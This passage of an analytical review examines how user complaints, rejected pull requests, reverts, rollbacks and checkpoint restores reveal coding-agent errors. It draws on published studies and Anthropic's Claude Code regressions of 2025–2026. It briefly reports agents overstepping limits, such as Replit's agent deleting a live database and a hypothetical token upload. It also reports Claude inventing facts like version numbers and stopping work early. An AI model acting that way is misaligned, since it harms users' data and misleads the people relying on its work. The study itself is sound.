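The corresponding sensitivity is 21%, the share of failed conversations in which users reacted to something. But in 63% of all the conversations, the user sent only one message and so had no chance to react in the chat. For failures in those conversations, *o*, as defined earlier, was close to zero. Among conversations with more than one user message, 50% of failures were invisible, which is the better figure for comparison with coding sessions.

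The models may also have labeled some conversations as failures when nothing went wrong. The most common pattern among the invisible failures is the "walkaway", in which the user leaves without a resolution or a complaint, but someone who got enough from a partial answer would leave the same way. When a second model repeated the final stage, it agreed with Opus on 94% of labels, but both had used the same summary of tags. When both were given only the conversations, they agreed on 86%. These figures don't measure how often the labels were correct.

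Potts and Sudhof had four newer models answer 2,000 of the old single-message requests. The failure rate fell from 41.7% to under 10%, and most of the remaining failures were again invisible. The design almost guaranteed that most failures would be invisible, because no user saw the new answers.

Of the ten most common subjects in the conversations, software development had the strongest association with visible failure, which the researchers attribute to expert users and to code being easy to check. But these users were asking a chatbot about code, not using an agent that edits files and runs commands. A user who asks a chatbot for a function sees all of it in the reply, while an agent may change 20 files and summarize the changes in three sentences. The 50% figure could therefore be too pessimistic for programming in a chat window and too optimistic for agents.

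Users' skill with AI seems to greatly affect whether failures are visible. *A paradox of AI fluency* (Potts and Sudhof, 2026), a second study of about 27,000 conversations, found that 59% of failures were visible among the most fluent users and 12% among the least fluent. Some of this difference is circular, as with Anthropic's ratings of expertise, because the model that rated fluency counted questioning and refining the answers as signs of it.

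The failure labels have a related problem because users' corrections were among the signs of failure. The models can find an error more easily when a user complains about it, which inflates the share of visible failures, most of all among users who complain often. This bias may also help explain why the most fluent users had failures in 64% of conversations and the least fluent in 24%, although fluent users also brought harder tasks.

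### Repairs that never reach the chat

Some users notice an error and fix it themselves without saying anything, so the chat log looks the same as if the code had been right. Nam, Omran and colleagues (2025), in *Prompting LLMs for Code Editing*, recorded how Google's developers used a tool that rewrites selected code on request. After accepting a rewrite, the developers' next action was to delete something in the same part of the code in 32.9% of cases, to type something in 28.7%, and to ask the tool again in only 11.9%.

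Much of that typing was probably ordinary work on the next few lines. But if only a third of these edits were repairs, the repairs would still outnumber all the new requests.

*How Do Developers Edit AI-Generated Code* (Liang, Bairathi and colleagues, 2026) followed 5,831 code completions that 1,141 developers had accepted, and found that developers abandoned 31% of them within 15 minutes. A language model classified 56% of the later edits as changing what the code did, 14% as improving its quality, 10% as adjusting details such as names and values, and 9% as removing the completion. A change in what the code does may correct a mistake or add a feature, so the share of edits that fixed mistakes is unknown.

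Both studies cover tools that write one passage at a time, and people may treat agents differently. In *Why AI Agents Still Need You* (2025), developers working with an agent rejected its changes only 10% of the time and went back to an earlier point in the chat on 15% of the issues they worked on. They preferred to keep refining imperfect code. If they asked the agent to make the refinements, those corrections would appear in a chat log but not in a count of rejections.

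SWE-chat gives a more direct measure for agents, because its logging tool tracks lines of code as well as messages. In Baumann and colleagues' breakdown, users left out about 30% of the lines agents wrote and overwrote roughly another 3%. Agents replaced about a quarter as many themselves (about 8%), usually after the user had pushed back.

In a check of 100 deletions, 92 did not reappear in the commit in any form. Not all of the deleted code was faulty, since leaving a temporary test script out of a commit also counts as deleting it. The 3% that users overwrote is probably closer to the amount of code they silently repaired before committing, though it also includes changes made for taste.

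Other repairs come later. *Do AI Coding Agents Log Like Humans?* (Ouatiti, Sayagh et al., 2026) examined 4,550 pull requests by agents, which are proposed changes that a project's maintainers review before merging. It focused on logging statements, the lines that make a program record what it is doing. In 77.2% of the pull requests that changed logging, someone revised the logging in a later commit, and people rather than bots made 72.5% of the individual revisions. Yet only 5.8% of these pull requests drew a review comment about logging.

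Counting comments would miss nearly all of this work. The pattern also holds for pull requests written by people, where the corresponding figures were 81.6% revised and 6.0% with a comment. Reviewers apparently fix logging without discussing it.

Logging faults are easy to overlook because they rarely break a build or fail a test. They matter when something else goes wrong and the record needed to diagnose it doesn't exist. Users see small coding slips but don't mention them, because changing a line is quicker than describing the problem. Chat logs therefore underestimate both kinds of error, but most of the slips are fixed before the code ships, while unnoticed logging faults remain.

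Users don't notice most security weaknesses, unhandled edge cases and plausible but wrong results, so a low rate of complaints about them doesn't mean they are rare.

### How far this gets to a sensitivity

These studies improve on counts of complaints by also examining sessions in which users raised no objection. They show that users often stay silent when something has gone wrong. However, none of them compared a random sample of sessions with what later happened to the software, so they don't establish sensitivity, meaning the share of coding agent errors that users object to.

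All three methods could miss the doubled tax in the invoice session. Semgrep has no general rule for how often a shop should charge tax, and the transcript shows only passing tests and a user who moved on. The session would then not be counted as an error or as a missed error.

When errors of this kind are missed, users appear to object to a larger share of errors than they do. Counting false scanner findings as errors, or satisfied users as walkaways, has the opposite effect. The sizes of these biases are unknown, so the 21% and 50% from chatbot conversations can't serve as upper or lower limits for coding agents.

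SWE-chat's projects are public, so researchers could run the random audit described earlier on data they already have. They could then follow the audited code through each project's history for several months, looking for bug reports, security fixes and reverts. Many faults would still go undetected, especially in small projects with few users, but the record would include what happened after the chat ended.

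## Repository records: rejected pull requests, reverted commits and restored checkpoints

A project's history continues after the chat ends, so it can reveal errors the user missed during the session. Maintainers reject pull requests and developers revert commits, and thousands of public projects record both. These records cover many more projects than the public session logs do, but they often omit the reason for the decision.

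### What a closed pull request can mean

A pull request is a proposal to add one or more commits from a separate branch to a project, and its author may be a coding agent. The project's automated tests usually run, people may comment or ask for changes, and someone then merges the pull request or closes it. Researchers count a pull request closed without merging as rejected.

Most studies of rejected agent pull requests use AIDev, a public dataset of almost a million pull requests by five agents. It covers December 2024 to July 2025, so the agents are more than a year out of date. *Why Agentic-PRs Get Rejected* (Nakashima, Ishimoto and colleagues, 2026) gives acceptance rates for the more popular projects in the dataset. These projects accepted 82.6% of closed pull requests by people, 85.8% by Codex, 55.5% by Devin and 55.0% by GitHub Copilot. If rejection rates were proportional to error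 rates, Copilot would have failed about two and a half times as often as people, and Codex less often than people.

A rejected pull request is not a reliable sign that the agent failed. Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues (2026), in *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?*, examined 353 rejected agent pull requests from projects with at least 500 GitHub stars. In 35.7% of them the agent had failed, meaning that tests failed or a reviewer wrote that the change didn't work. Another 31.2% were rejected for workflow reasons, such as being a duplicate, being inactive for a long time or having been opened only as a test. The remaining 33.1% had no visible reason. As a sign of agent failure, rejection therefore has a precision of between 35.7% and 68.8%, depending on how many of the unexplained cases were failures.

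Precision also depends on the agent. Peralta and colleagues found a clear failure in 47.8% of Codex's rejected pull requests but only 24.2% of Devin's. Devin can close its own pull requests after seven days without activity, and Nakashima and colleagues attributed 32.1% of its rejections to inactivity. If Devin's developer lengthened that period, rejections would be recorded later and some might not occur, even if the code were the same.

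What a rejection indicates also depends on who closes the pull request. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (Farrag, 2026) points out that developers open many agent pull requests under their own accounts. When the developer who gave the agent the task closes the request, the closure is a user signal much like a rejected edit. When another maintainer closes it, the rejection is a second opinion on work that the user may already have considered good enough to submit. Users who inspect the work carefully before submitting it will also have fewer rejections, even though the agent makes just as many errors.

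### Why studies of rejections disagree

In *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?*, Ehsani, Al Mujahid and colleagues (2026) sampled 600 rejected agent pull requests, of which 562 were still accessible. The largest group, 228 (38% of the 600), had closed without meaningful human involvement, which the researchers call reviewer abandonment. Another 142 were duplicates, and 99 had failed the project's builds or tests.

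In *Understanding the Rejection of Fixes Generated by Agentic Pull Requests*, Abujadallah, Arabat and Sayagh (2026) looked only at bug fixes, where a rejection seems more likely to have a technical cause. They still found no clear reason for about half of the rejections. The table compares the four studies, but the last two rows match only roughly because the studies use different categories.

| | Peralta and colleagues | Ehsani and colleagues | Nakashima and colleagues | Abujadallah and colleagues |
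|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent pull requests examined | 353 | 562 | 545 | 306 |
| Main evidence | Comments, test results, how the request closed | Comments and test results | Comments | Comments, test results, linked material |
| Faulty code or failed tests | 36% | 24% | 1% | 13% |
| No visible reason or no human review | 33% | 41% | 69% | 49% |

Peralta's and Ehsani's results differ partly because of sampling. Peralta and colleagues removed pull requests on which only bots had commented, including 654 rejected ones, while Ehsani and colleagues kept such pull requests. If none of those 654 had a visible reason, putting them back would raise the unexplained share from 33% to 43%, close to Ehsani's 41%, and lower the share of clear failures from 36% to 30%. Ehsani and colleagues also included projects with as few as 100 stars, which could explain the remaining difference.

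Sampling doesn't explain the much higher figure from Nakashima and colleagues, who took 109 rejected pull requests from each agent. Weighting their results by the mix of agents in Peralta's sample would lower the share of pull requests without feedback by only two points, from 69% to 67%. Their figure is probably higher because they looked for the reason for each rejection in the review discussion. If a pull request fails its tests and someone closes it without comment, Peralta and colleagues can count an agent failure, but Nakashima and colleagues have no stated reason to record.

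Assigning the categories also requires judgement. Abujadallah and colleagues had two people label each bug fix independently, and a third person had to settle 93 of the 306 cases.

Maintainers also often reject people's pull requests without explanation. Nakashima and colleagues found no explanation for 62.4% of the 109 such rejections they examined. They cite an older study by Gousios and colleagues of 350 unmerged pull requests, in which coordination and communication problems mattered more than code defects. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (2025) similarly reports that most rejections of Claude Code's pull requests resulted from the project's circumstances rather than flaws in the code. Projects accepted 83.8% of Claude Code's pull requests, compared with 91.0% of those by people.

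Agents may add to the number of harmless rejections because another attempt takes so little effort. *Why Are AI Agent Involved Pull Requests (Fix-Related) Remain Unmerged?* (2026) found that the most common reason for closing a bug fix was that another pull request had already solved the problem, which accounted for 22.1% of 326 cases. If a developer has three agents attempt the same fix and merges the best result, the record shows two rejections, even if all three would have worked.

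### What review prevents and what it lets through

Rejecting a pull request can prevent harm, because the code never reaches the main branch. But the closing date is a poor guide to when anyone noticed a problem. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) covers agent pull requests that tried to fix slow code. The accepted ones were merged after a median of 1.2 hours, while the 480 rejected ones closed after a median of 24.3 hours. About a quarter of the rejections took more than a week. Devin closed most of its own long-running pull requests, often without any human reply, so those delays reflect its inactivity rule. Another 37% of rejections came within a day and had no human comment.

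Many merged pull requests also get little visible review. Peralta and colleagues examined 364 and found no sign in 79.1% of them that a reviewer had asked for revisions or added commits. Some of these may have been correct from the start, and developers may have checked others outside GitHub.

In *Who Finishes the Job?*, Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026) looked for errors among merged pull requests. They searched for later fixes that changed at least one of the same files within 30 days, then had a language model judge whether each fix repaired the earlier pull request's change. In a check against human labels, 90% of the fixes the model accepted were genuine. By this measure, 4.5% of merged agent pull requests needed a fix.

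Both studies draw on the same part of AIDev, so combining them gives a rough estimate of rejection's sensitivity. Peralta's 3,620 rejected pull requests would include about 1,290 clear failures, and the 6,179 merged ones would include about 280 that needed a fix. Rejection would appear to catch 82% of the known failures. This figure is subject to the verification bias described earlier, because merged failures are counted only if somebody found them within a month and repaired them in a separate pull request that touched the same file. The count would include the doubled invoice tax but not a security flaw that nobody discovered for a year. Failing tests also make a pull request easier to catch than a fault that passes them, so the 82% is weak evidence of how well rejection detects dangerous errors.

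Takerngsaksiri and colleagues also tested whether anything visible at merge time predicted a later fix. Most differences were negligible or small, but within the same repository, a pull request with ten times as many commits had 6.1 times the odds of needing a later fix. Extra commits can mean that reviewers repeatedly sent the work back or that the change was large. If the effect holds after accounting for size, rework before the merge would be a leading signal in the stricter sense, because it comes before a separate record of the error.

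### How often developers revert agents' work

A revert undoes code that has already passed whatever review it received. Two studies compare how often code written by agents and by people is reverted. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) followed about 26,000 merged pull requests for 90 days. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (Khosravani and Mockus, 2026) compared individual commits, including those by the open-source agents Aider and OpenHands.

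| Study and unit | Agent | Agent's work reverted | People's work reverted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kraishan, pull requests | Codex | 6.1% | 11.5% |
| | Claude Code | 10.5% | 11.5% |
| | Cursor | 11.4% | 11.5% |
| | Copilot | 12.5% | 11.5% |
| | Devin | 14.5% | 11.5% |
| Khosravani and Mockus, commits | Aider | 0.17% | 0.90% |
| | Claude Code | 1.1% | 1.6% |
| | OpenHands | 1.38% | 1.03% |

Claude Code's revert rate is almost ten times as high in one study as in the other. A pull request can contain several commits, which gives developers more to revert, but this probably isn't enough to explain the gap. If each human commit independently had a 1.6% chance of being reverted, a pull request would need seven or eight commits to reach a rate of about 11.5%.

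Kraishan's method probably explains much of the rest. For each pull request, he took the file it had changed most and looked for later commits to that file with a message suggesting a revert. He didn't establish that the revert undid that particular pull request. If 20 pull requests over two months each changed the invoice page more than any other file, and a developer then reverted one of them, all 20 could count as reverted. The percentages are better read as the chance that someone later reverts something in the same file.

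The comparison between Codex and people also draws on partly different repositories. Kraishan took the human pull requests from 810 repositories that agents also used, but at least 45% of the Codex pull requests came from other repositories. Codex's low rate could partly reflect projects where developers seldom use reverts.

Devin's high rate may be no more reliable. In *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026) followed 854,139 lines from 2,802 merged pull requests and compared Devin's code with human code across repositories in 22 ways. When they treated every line as independent, 15 of the comparisons showed that developers changed Devin's code significantly sooner. But lines in one project often change together, for example when someone reorganises a folder. After the researchers allowed for this, only 3 of the 22 results remained significant,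 about as many as they got with randomly shuffled labels. Kraishan's tests don't account for pull requests from the same repository either, so a few unusual projects could be responsible for Devin's high rate.

Khosravani and Mockus can't be sure which commits people wrote. Cursor, for example, left almost no trace in the commits they searched, so some of its commits must be in the group they counted as human. Searching for Claude Code's account would have found only 3.3% of the Claude Code commits that they identified by combining several methods. They also found that a census of pull requests would miss 79% of the repositories where commits show that Claude Code was used, so studies of rejected pull requests and studies of reverted commits largely describe different users.

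Kraishan reports only 90-day totals, so it's unclear how quickly the reverts came. Fixes give some idea of the timing. In Takerngsaksiri's data, half of the fixes made within 30 days came in the first week, for agents and people alike. In Rahman's earlier results, which count changes made for any reason, developers had changed or deleted 12.0% of Devin's merged lines within 14 days, compared with 9.6% of people's lines and 8.3% of lines from the other four agents.

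### Reverts as labels for defects

Kraishan did not sort the reverts by cause, and neither did Khosravani and Mockus. Developers undo commits that break the build or fail in production, but also commits that they merged too early, that clash with someone else's work or that add a feature the company has decided to postpone. Khosravani and Mockus suggest that OpenHands has a higher rate because people often use it in new projects, where they experiment more.

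Researchers used project histories to label defective code long before coding agents existed. The well-known SZZ algorithm starts from a commit that fixes a bug, traces the lines the fix changed back to the commit that last touched them, and labels that earlier commit as the source of the bug. A Git revert needs no such tracing because its message identifies the undone commit, but it doesn't establish that the commit was faulty.

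Labels based on the wording of commits and bug reports have often been wrong. Rahman and colleagues cite research that found 33.8% of bug reports misclassified in five projects. A widely cited comparison of programming languages used keywords to label bug fixes, with 36% false positives. After other researchers modelled these errors and the differences between projects, the number of languages associated with defects fell from 11 to 4.

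Coding agents can cause new errors in keyword searches. Rahman's team searched for "auth" to find security work, but the search also matched "Co-authored-by", a line that agents add to their commits. This raised the apparent share of preventive changes to agents' code to 29.7%, compared with 18.8% for people's code. A search for "revert" would also match a commit that adds a button for reverting an invoice to a draft, and it would miss a commit in which a developer deletes a faulty function by hand.

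Khosravani and Mockus used a simplified version of the SZZ idea as a second test. When a person fixed a bug in a file, they checked whether an agent had made the previous commit to that file. Agents had done so less often than their share of commits would predict, and Claude Code had done so at a third of the expected rate. This is some evidence against the idea that agents' commits cause more bugs, but the test only counts bugs that people have found and fixed, and the agents may have worked on newer files that had had less time to fail.

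### A steady revert rate while quality falls

Suproteem Sarkar at the University of Chicago studied what happened after Cursor made its agent the default way of generating code. He compared 24 organisations that used Cursor with 8 similar ones that didn't, according to LeadDev's *New study suggests major productivity boost when using Cursor's coding agent* (2025). The organisations using Cursor merged 39% more pull requests, their short-term revert rate didn't rise significantly, and bug fixes made up a smaller share of their merges. RDEL's *What skills become most valuable when developers work with AI agents?* adds that the revert result covers the following six months.

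This is encouraging, but a result based on 32 organisations could miss a moderate change in a rare event. A steady revert rate also means more reverts as merges increase. At a constant 2%, an organisation that went from 100 to 139 merges a week would go from 2 reverts a week to almost 3.

The fall in the share of bug fixes is ambiguous for the same reason. If 30 of the original 100 merges were bug fixes and 38 of the later 139 were, the share would fall from 30% to 27% although the number of fixes rose by more than a quarter. In Khosravani and Mockus's data, by contrast, bug fixes made up a larger share of commits in 18 of 20 projects after they adopted Claude Code. A rise in bug fixes could mean that a team found more bugs or that it used the agent to work through old ones.

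*Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2026) compared the code in 806 public repositories that had added a Cursor configuration file with the code in 1,380 matched repositories that hadn't. It used a difference-in-differences analysis, which compares how the two groups changed. For example, if warnings rose from 100 to 150 in projects that adopted Cursor and from 100 to 115 in the others, the estimated effect would be an increase of about 30% (150 / 115). The method assumes that both groups would have followed the same trend without Cursor, and their trends before adoption didn't contradict this.

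The study by He and colleagues found that Cursor raised the number of warnings from an automated code checker by 30% and code complexity by about 41%. Developers added three to five times as many lines in the first month, but that gain disappeared after two months, while the extra warnings and complexity remained. The study also found evidence that these problems slowed later development. Some warnings are false alarms, and complex code isn't necessarily wrong, so the results are a better measure of how hard the code is to maintain than of errors.

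The two Cursor studies don't directly contradict each other. Sarkar studied organisations, while half of the repositories that He and colleagues studied had three contributors or fewer. He and colleagues also didn't measure reverts, so the two studies can't show that the revert rate held steady while quality fell in the same projects.

Developers rarely revert a commit because it makes a function harder to read. The harm builds up over many commits, and by the time someone notices, other code depends on them. Readability could therefore decline for months without affecting the revert rate.

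Agents also make repairs easier, which gives developers less reason to revert. Suppose 4 of every 100 merges contain a serious fault and developers revert 2 of them. If the number of faulty merges later rises to 8, but developers ask the agent to repair most of them and still revert only 2, the revert rate remains 2%. In the terms used earlier, the error rate *e* has doubled while *a*, the share of noticed errors that lead to a revert, has halved.

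Takerngsaksiri's results fit this explanation. The odds of needing a fix were 1.62 times as high for agents' merges as for people's merges in the same repositories, and 69.6% of the fixes to agents' merges came from the same agent. Codex needed fixes slightly more often than the other agents, although it had by far the lowest revert rate in Kraishan's study. Different methods could also produce that contrast, but a company would have rated Codex best or worst depending on whether it tracked only reverts or only fixes.

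A product's revert rate can therefore give early warning of a rise in incidents only if developers keep responding to faults in the same way. Counting reverts and follow-up fixes together would reduce the effect of changes in how they respond. Reverting a single change can still prevent harm if the code hasn't been released, or limit the harm if it has.

### Rollbacks and failed deployments

A deployment rollback returns a running service to an earlier version. The change failure rate is the share of deployments that cause a failure needing a rollback or an urgent repair. Both track consequential errors more closely than Git reverts do, because something has usually gone wrong for users or is about to.

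Public evidence on AI tools comes mainly from DORA, Google's research programme on software delivery. According to *93% of Developers Use AI Coding Tools. Productivity Hasn't Moved*, DORA has linked AI adoption to both faster delivery and greater instability. This is less reassuring than the steady revert rate Sarkar found, but it is only an association, and teams that adopt AI may differ from other teams in other ways.

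A rollback usually comes too late to warn of the harm that prompted it, but a company can use it to test earlier signals. It can serve as an independent check because an automatic monitor can trigger it after a jump in error messages, whether or not the developer objected to the agent's work. The company could check whether rejections or complaints were more common in the sessions behind failed deployments than in other sessions. To do this, it must trace the fault to a particular commit, because one deployment may contain 40 commits from people and agents, and a rollback removes all of them. Operators can also roll back a service without changing its Git history, so a search for reverts may miss the incident.

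### What a restored checkpoint leaves behind

A checkpoint restore comes much earlier than a rollback, often within minutes of the mistake and before the user has committed anything, so it can prevent a bad edit from doing harm. Researchers have studied restores far less than pull requests, partly because restores happen on the user's own machine and leave nothing in the project's history. The 15% figure from *Why AI Agents Still Need You*, mentioned earlier, is one of the few related measurements, and it doesn't separate bad code from experiments the developer always planned to discard.

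The user's next message after restoring the files would help to show whether she was correcting a mistake or comparing results. She is probably correcting a mistake if she writes "keep the library this time", but may only be comparing results if she sends the same request to a different model.

As the invoice session showed, a restore can undo only some of an agent's changes. This limit is a bigger problem for anyone using restores as a sign of serious errors. The table compares a Claude Code restore with a Git revert for four kinds of mistake.

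| What the agent did | Checkpoint restore | Git revert | What the user needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewrote a source file with its editing tool | Brings the file back | Brings it back if the change was committed | Either one |
| Deleted uncommitted files with a shell command | Doesn't bring them back | Doesn't bring them back | A separate backup |
| Ran a faulty migration on a live database | Leaves the database as it is | Can undo the script, but not its effect on the data | A database backup |
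| Uploaded a login token to another service | Leaves the token exposed | Leaves the token exposed | A new token, with the old one cancelled |

Restoring a checkpoint can undo an agent's changes to saved files, but not damage elsewhere, such as the deletion of a live database by Replit's agent in 2025. A user who understands this won't try a restore after such an error, but one who doesn't may try it, find the data still missing and leave a record that looks the same as an abandoned experiment.

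Restores could therefore become less frequent as errors become more serious. If a new version of an agent makes fewer clumsy edits but runs more commands on live systems, users will restore fewer checkpoints while their risk increases. Other logs provide better evidence of serious accidents, such as records of databases recovered from backups or login tokens revoked. Infrastructure and security teams usually keep these logs, so a company that looks only at its coding tools' data won't see them.

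## Case reports: complaints before confirmed faults, and accidents without warning

Vendors sometimes publish accounts of their own faults, including when each began and ended. Comparing these dates with the dates of user complaints gives a rough test of whether complaints come early enough to help. Verification bias makes complaints look more useful in this test than they are, because vendors often start looking for a fault only after users have complained.

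### Claude Code in the spring of 2026

On March 4, 2026, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort from high to medium. This setting influences how long the model thinks before it acts. Users soon reported that the tool felt less intelligent, according to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*. The company began investigating in early March but at first couldn't distinguish these reports from normal variation in feedback.

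Two more faults followed. On March 26, Anthropic shipped a change that was supposed to delete old reasoning once from sessions idle for over an hour. Because of a bug, Claude Code kept deleting reasoning on every later turn, so the agent had little record of why it had made its earlier choices. Users found the agent forgetful and repetitive. On April 16, Anthropic told Claude to write no more than 25 words between tool calls and usually no more than 100 in its final answer, and the quality of its code fell.

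The best-known complaint came on April 2, when Stella Laurenzo, a senior director at AMD whose engineers work on compilers, filed issue 42796 on Claude Code's GitHub page. She argued that the February updates had made the tool unusable for complex engineering. The issue had more than 2,200 reactions within days, according to vibecodehq's *An AMD Director Documented Claude Code's Quality Collapse* (2026). Boris Cherny, who heads Claude Code, replied on April 6. Anthropic restored the higher effort setting on April 7, fixed the reasoning bug on April 10, removed the word limits on April 20 and published its explanation on April 23.

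By then, Fortune (2026) reported, several heavy users had said they were cancelling their subscriptions. Cancelling is a bigger step than complaining, so it is probably a more serious signal. But Anthropic was also reportedly changing its prices for business customers, and some of the anger may have been about money.

### What 6,852 session files showed

Laurenzo's complaint came with an analysis of 6,852 session files containing 234,760 tool calls. Her collaborator Ben Vanik published a copy as *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* (benvanik, 2026), noting that Claude had written it from his data. The analysis includes one of the few public time series of interruptions.

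| | Jan 30–Feb 12 | Feb 13–Mar 7 | Mar 8–23 | Mar 24–Apr 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User interruptions per 1,000 tool calls | 0.9 | 1.9 | 5.9 | 11.4 |
| Files read per edit | 6.6 | 2.8 | 2.0 | Not given |
| Edits to files the agent hadn't recently read | 6.2% | 24.2% | 33.7% | Not given |
| Bursts of visible self-correction per 1,000 tool calls | 8.2 | 15.9 | 21.0 | 26.6 |

The interruption rate rose more than twelvefold. The other published percentages imply that the number of interruptions rose from only about 15 in the first period to about 570 in the third, so chance can't explain the increase.

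A change in supervision could explain part of it. In February, Vanik ran one to three sessions at a time. In early March he ran ten or more, and after March 8 he went back to supervising single sessions. A user who watches one session closely will probably interrupt it more often per tool call than a user with ten sessions open, even if the agent is the same.

Vanik's highest interruption rate was informative because it was so far above his own baseline. On its own it would not have looked alarming, since it was close to the 7.5 to 10 interruptions per 1,000 actions roughly estimated earlier for Claude Code users in general.

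The number of reads per edit doesn't depend on whether anyone is watching, so it is better evidence that the agent had started to work differently, though it does depend on the task. The ratio fell from 21.8 in the first week to 6.3 in the second, before the earliest product change that Anthropic later offered as an explanation. The first week contained only three days of data, so a few unusual sessions could account for the drop.

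Vanik also proposed a leading indicator, based on a script he had written to automate a common kind of pushback. When Claude tries to end its turn with a message containing a phrase such as "good stopping point" or "should I continue?", the script blocks it, prompts it to keep working, and logs the case. The script fired 173 times in the 17 days after March 8 and never before that date.

Vanik added each phrase after an incident in which Claude had used it, so the earlier zero is not a real baseline. Searching the February transcripts for the same phrases would have given a fairer comparison. The published categories also add up to 149, but the daily counts add up to 176. The indicator could still be useful if a vendor fixed the list of phrases in advance and ran the same search across many users.

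The reported 80-fold rise in requests to the model between February and March is even less reliable. Vanik's table lists 5,608 user prompts in February but only 1,498 requests. A prompt normally needs at least one request, so February's request count must be incomplete.

The share of Vanik's messages with signs of frustration also rose, from 5.8% before March 8 to 9.8% afterwards. In *Issue: Claude Code is unusable for complex engineering tasks with Feb updates*, the Hacker News discussion of Laurenzo's report, another user found that his own swearing had roughly doubled in a week. He concluded, "Either the model has degraded, or my patience has," but it isn't possible to tell which from message logs alone.

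### What Anthropic confirmed and disputed

The report blamed Anthropic for cutting back the model's reasoning and then hiding it from users. It estimated that the typical length of a reasoning block had fallen by 67% by late February. Between March 5 and March 12, the reasoning disappeared from the logs altogether.

Cherny, posting on Hacker News as bcherny, disputed the second part. He wrote that hiding the reasoning changed only what users could see, not how much the model reasoned. He acknowledged that the model had begun setting its own reasoning length on February 9, with the release of Opus 4.6, and that the default effort had dropped to medium in early March. Only the first change came early enough to explain a decline in February.

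Cherny found a more specific problem after a user in the discussion sent him the identifiers of several bad sessions. In the turns where Claude had made up facts, such as a version number, it had done no reasoning, even though the user had set effort to high. The turns with deep reasoning were correct. He suggested switching off the feature that lets the model choose how long to reason. One user reported a huge improvement, but the user who had supplied the sessions soon reported similar errors with the feature off. Anthropic's April 23 account of three faults doesn't include this problem.

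Anthropic confirmed that its changes had made Claude Code worse, but it did not confirm the report's explanation. Most of the fall in reads per edit happened before March 4, when the first confirmed fault began. The model's new control over its reasoning or a change in Vanik's work could have caused that earlier decline. According to vibecodehq, Laurenzo wrote that no effort setting had fixed the agent's habit of stopping early or taking the easiest route, which also suggests that the lower default effort setting was not her team's main problem.

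Anthropic said it never intentionally degrades its models. Vanik's data offer little support for the suspicion that the company limited reasoning at busy times. After March 8, estimated reasoning was shorter during the evening and night combined than during working hours.

Several participants in the Hacker News discussion had noticed no decline. Some break work into small steps and review each one, and another pointed to an independent performance tracker that showed no problem. They and the users who complained could both be right about their own sessions, since the reasoning bug affected only sessions left idle for an hour.

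### How early the complaints came

The March complaints came after the first fault had begun, so they could only help end the harm sooner. The table dates the first complaint to March 8 because Vanik's report cites an independent report of worse quality on that day. Anthropic's account suggests some complaints came a few days earlier.

| Fault | In effect | Days in effect | From March 8 to the fix | From Laurenzo's report to the fix |
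|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower default effort | March 4 to April 7 | 34 | 30 days | 5 days |
| Reasoning deleted every turn | March 26 to April 10 | 15 | Fault began later | 8 days |
| Word limits | April 16 to April 20 | 4 | Fault began later | Fault began later |

The March complaints can't have warned of the second and third faults, which didn't exist yet. The 46 days between those complaints and the April 23 announcement are therefore not a meaningful lead time for two of the three faults.

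Even the 30 days for the first fault reflect the time it took to persuade Anthropic more than the time it took to detect the problem. Anthropic knew it had lowered the default and had told users so in the product. It learned from the complaints that users minded more than it had expected. Most users still kept the medium setting, even after Anthropic made the choice more prominent, so users' settings would have given a different impression from the complaints.

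### Why Anthropic's own tests did not raise the alarm

Anthropic's tests did show the effect of lower effort, which was "slightly lower intelligence" and much shorter waits on most tasks. Anthropic judged the trade-off worthwhile, and more testing of the same kind would not have corrected that judgement.

The reasoning bug was harder to find. It got past human and automated code review, several kinds of automated test and use by Anthropic's own staff. It appeared only after an idle hour, and two unrelated experiments made it difficult to reproduce inside the company. Engineers needed more than a week to find and confirm the cause. The bug also made sessions more expensive to run, and Anthropic believes this led to complaints that users were reaching their usage limits too fast. An analyst sorting complaints by topic would have separated these from the complaints about forgetfulness.

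Anthropic tested the word limits for several weeks and found no decline in the evaluations it ran. During the investigation, it removed lines from Claude's instructions one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3% drop. Few individual users could have noticed a change that small. A relative drop of 3% would take an agent from 80 completed tasks out of 100 to about 78. General complaints about Claude Code prompted the tests that revealed the fault.

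Anthropic is well placed to test user signals on this episode because it knows when each fault began and ended and can identify the sessions that had been idle for more than an hour. If interruptions and rejections rose in those sessions between March 26 and April 10, but not in other sessions, that would be strong evidence that these signals respond to a real fault. The company has not published such a comparison.

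It did say that users who sent reports through `/feedback` or posted reproducible examples made the fixes possible. It also promised to have more of its staff use the public version of Claude Code and to release risky changes more gradually.

### The faults of August and September 2025

Something similar had happened the previous summer. Developers complained on Reddit, X and YouTube, mainly from late August, that Claude's code was getting worse, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms technical bugs after weeks of complaints* (2025). Some posted detailed bug reports, and others just wrote that Claude had become much worse.

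The first bug had been present for about three weeks when the wave of complaints came. *Model output quality* (2025), Anthropic's incident record, dates this bug from August 5 to September 4 and shows its effects increasing on August 29. A second bug lasted from August 26 to September 5. The complaints preceded the fixes by roughly one to two weeks. Anthropic published its technical account on September 17.

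Anthropic described three infrastructure faults, which The Decoder summarises in *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop*. Its systems sent some requests to the wrong servers, inserted odd characters or broken code into some answers, and selected poorer responses more often than they should have. The symptoms differed by model and platform, which made users' reports look inconsistent. Internal checks didn't catch the faults right away, and Anthropic identified them only after many user reports.

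The complaints may have started late because the first bug was initially too rare to stand out. Suppose 100,000 sessions a day normally produce 1,000 complaints, give or take 100. A fault that triples the chance of a complaint in 2% of sessions adds only 40, which is hidden by the daily variation. If the fault spreads to 20% of sessions, it adds 400. Unless the vendor can separate the affected group from everyone else, it can detect a small fault from complaints only once enough people are affected.

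### A wave of complaints with no large fault

Complaints about declining quality often turn out to be unfounded, as Willison (2025) remarked in *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality*. One explanation is that a new model impresses people at first, they give it harder work, and then they notice its failures. But Willison made the remark when Anthropic confirmed another real problem in August 2025, a faulty upgrade that affected Opus 4.1 for 56.5 hours. In April 2026, Willison (2026) concluded in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* that the complaints about Claude Code had been "grounded in real problems".

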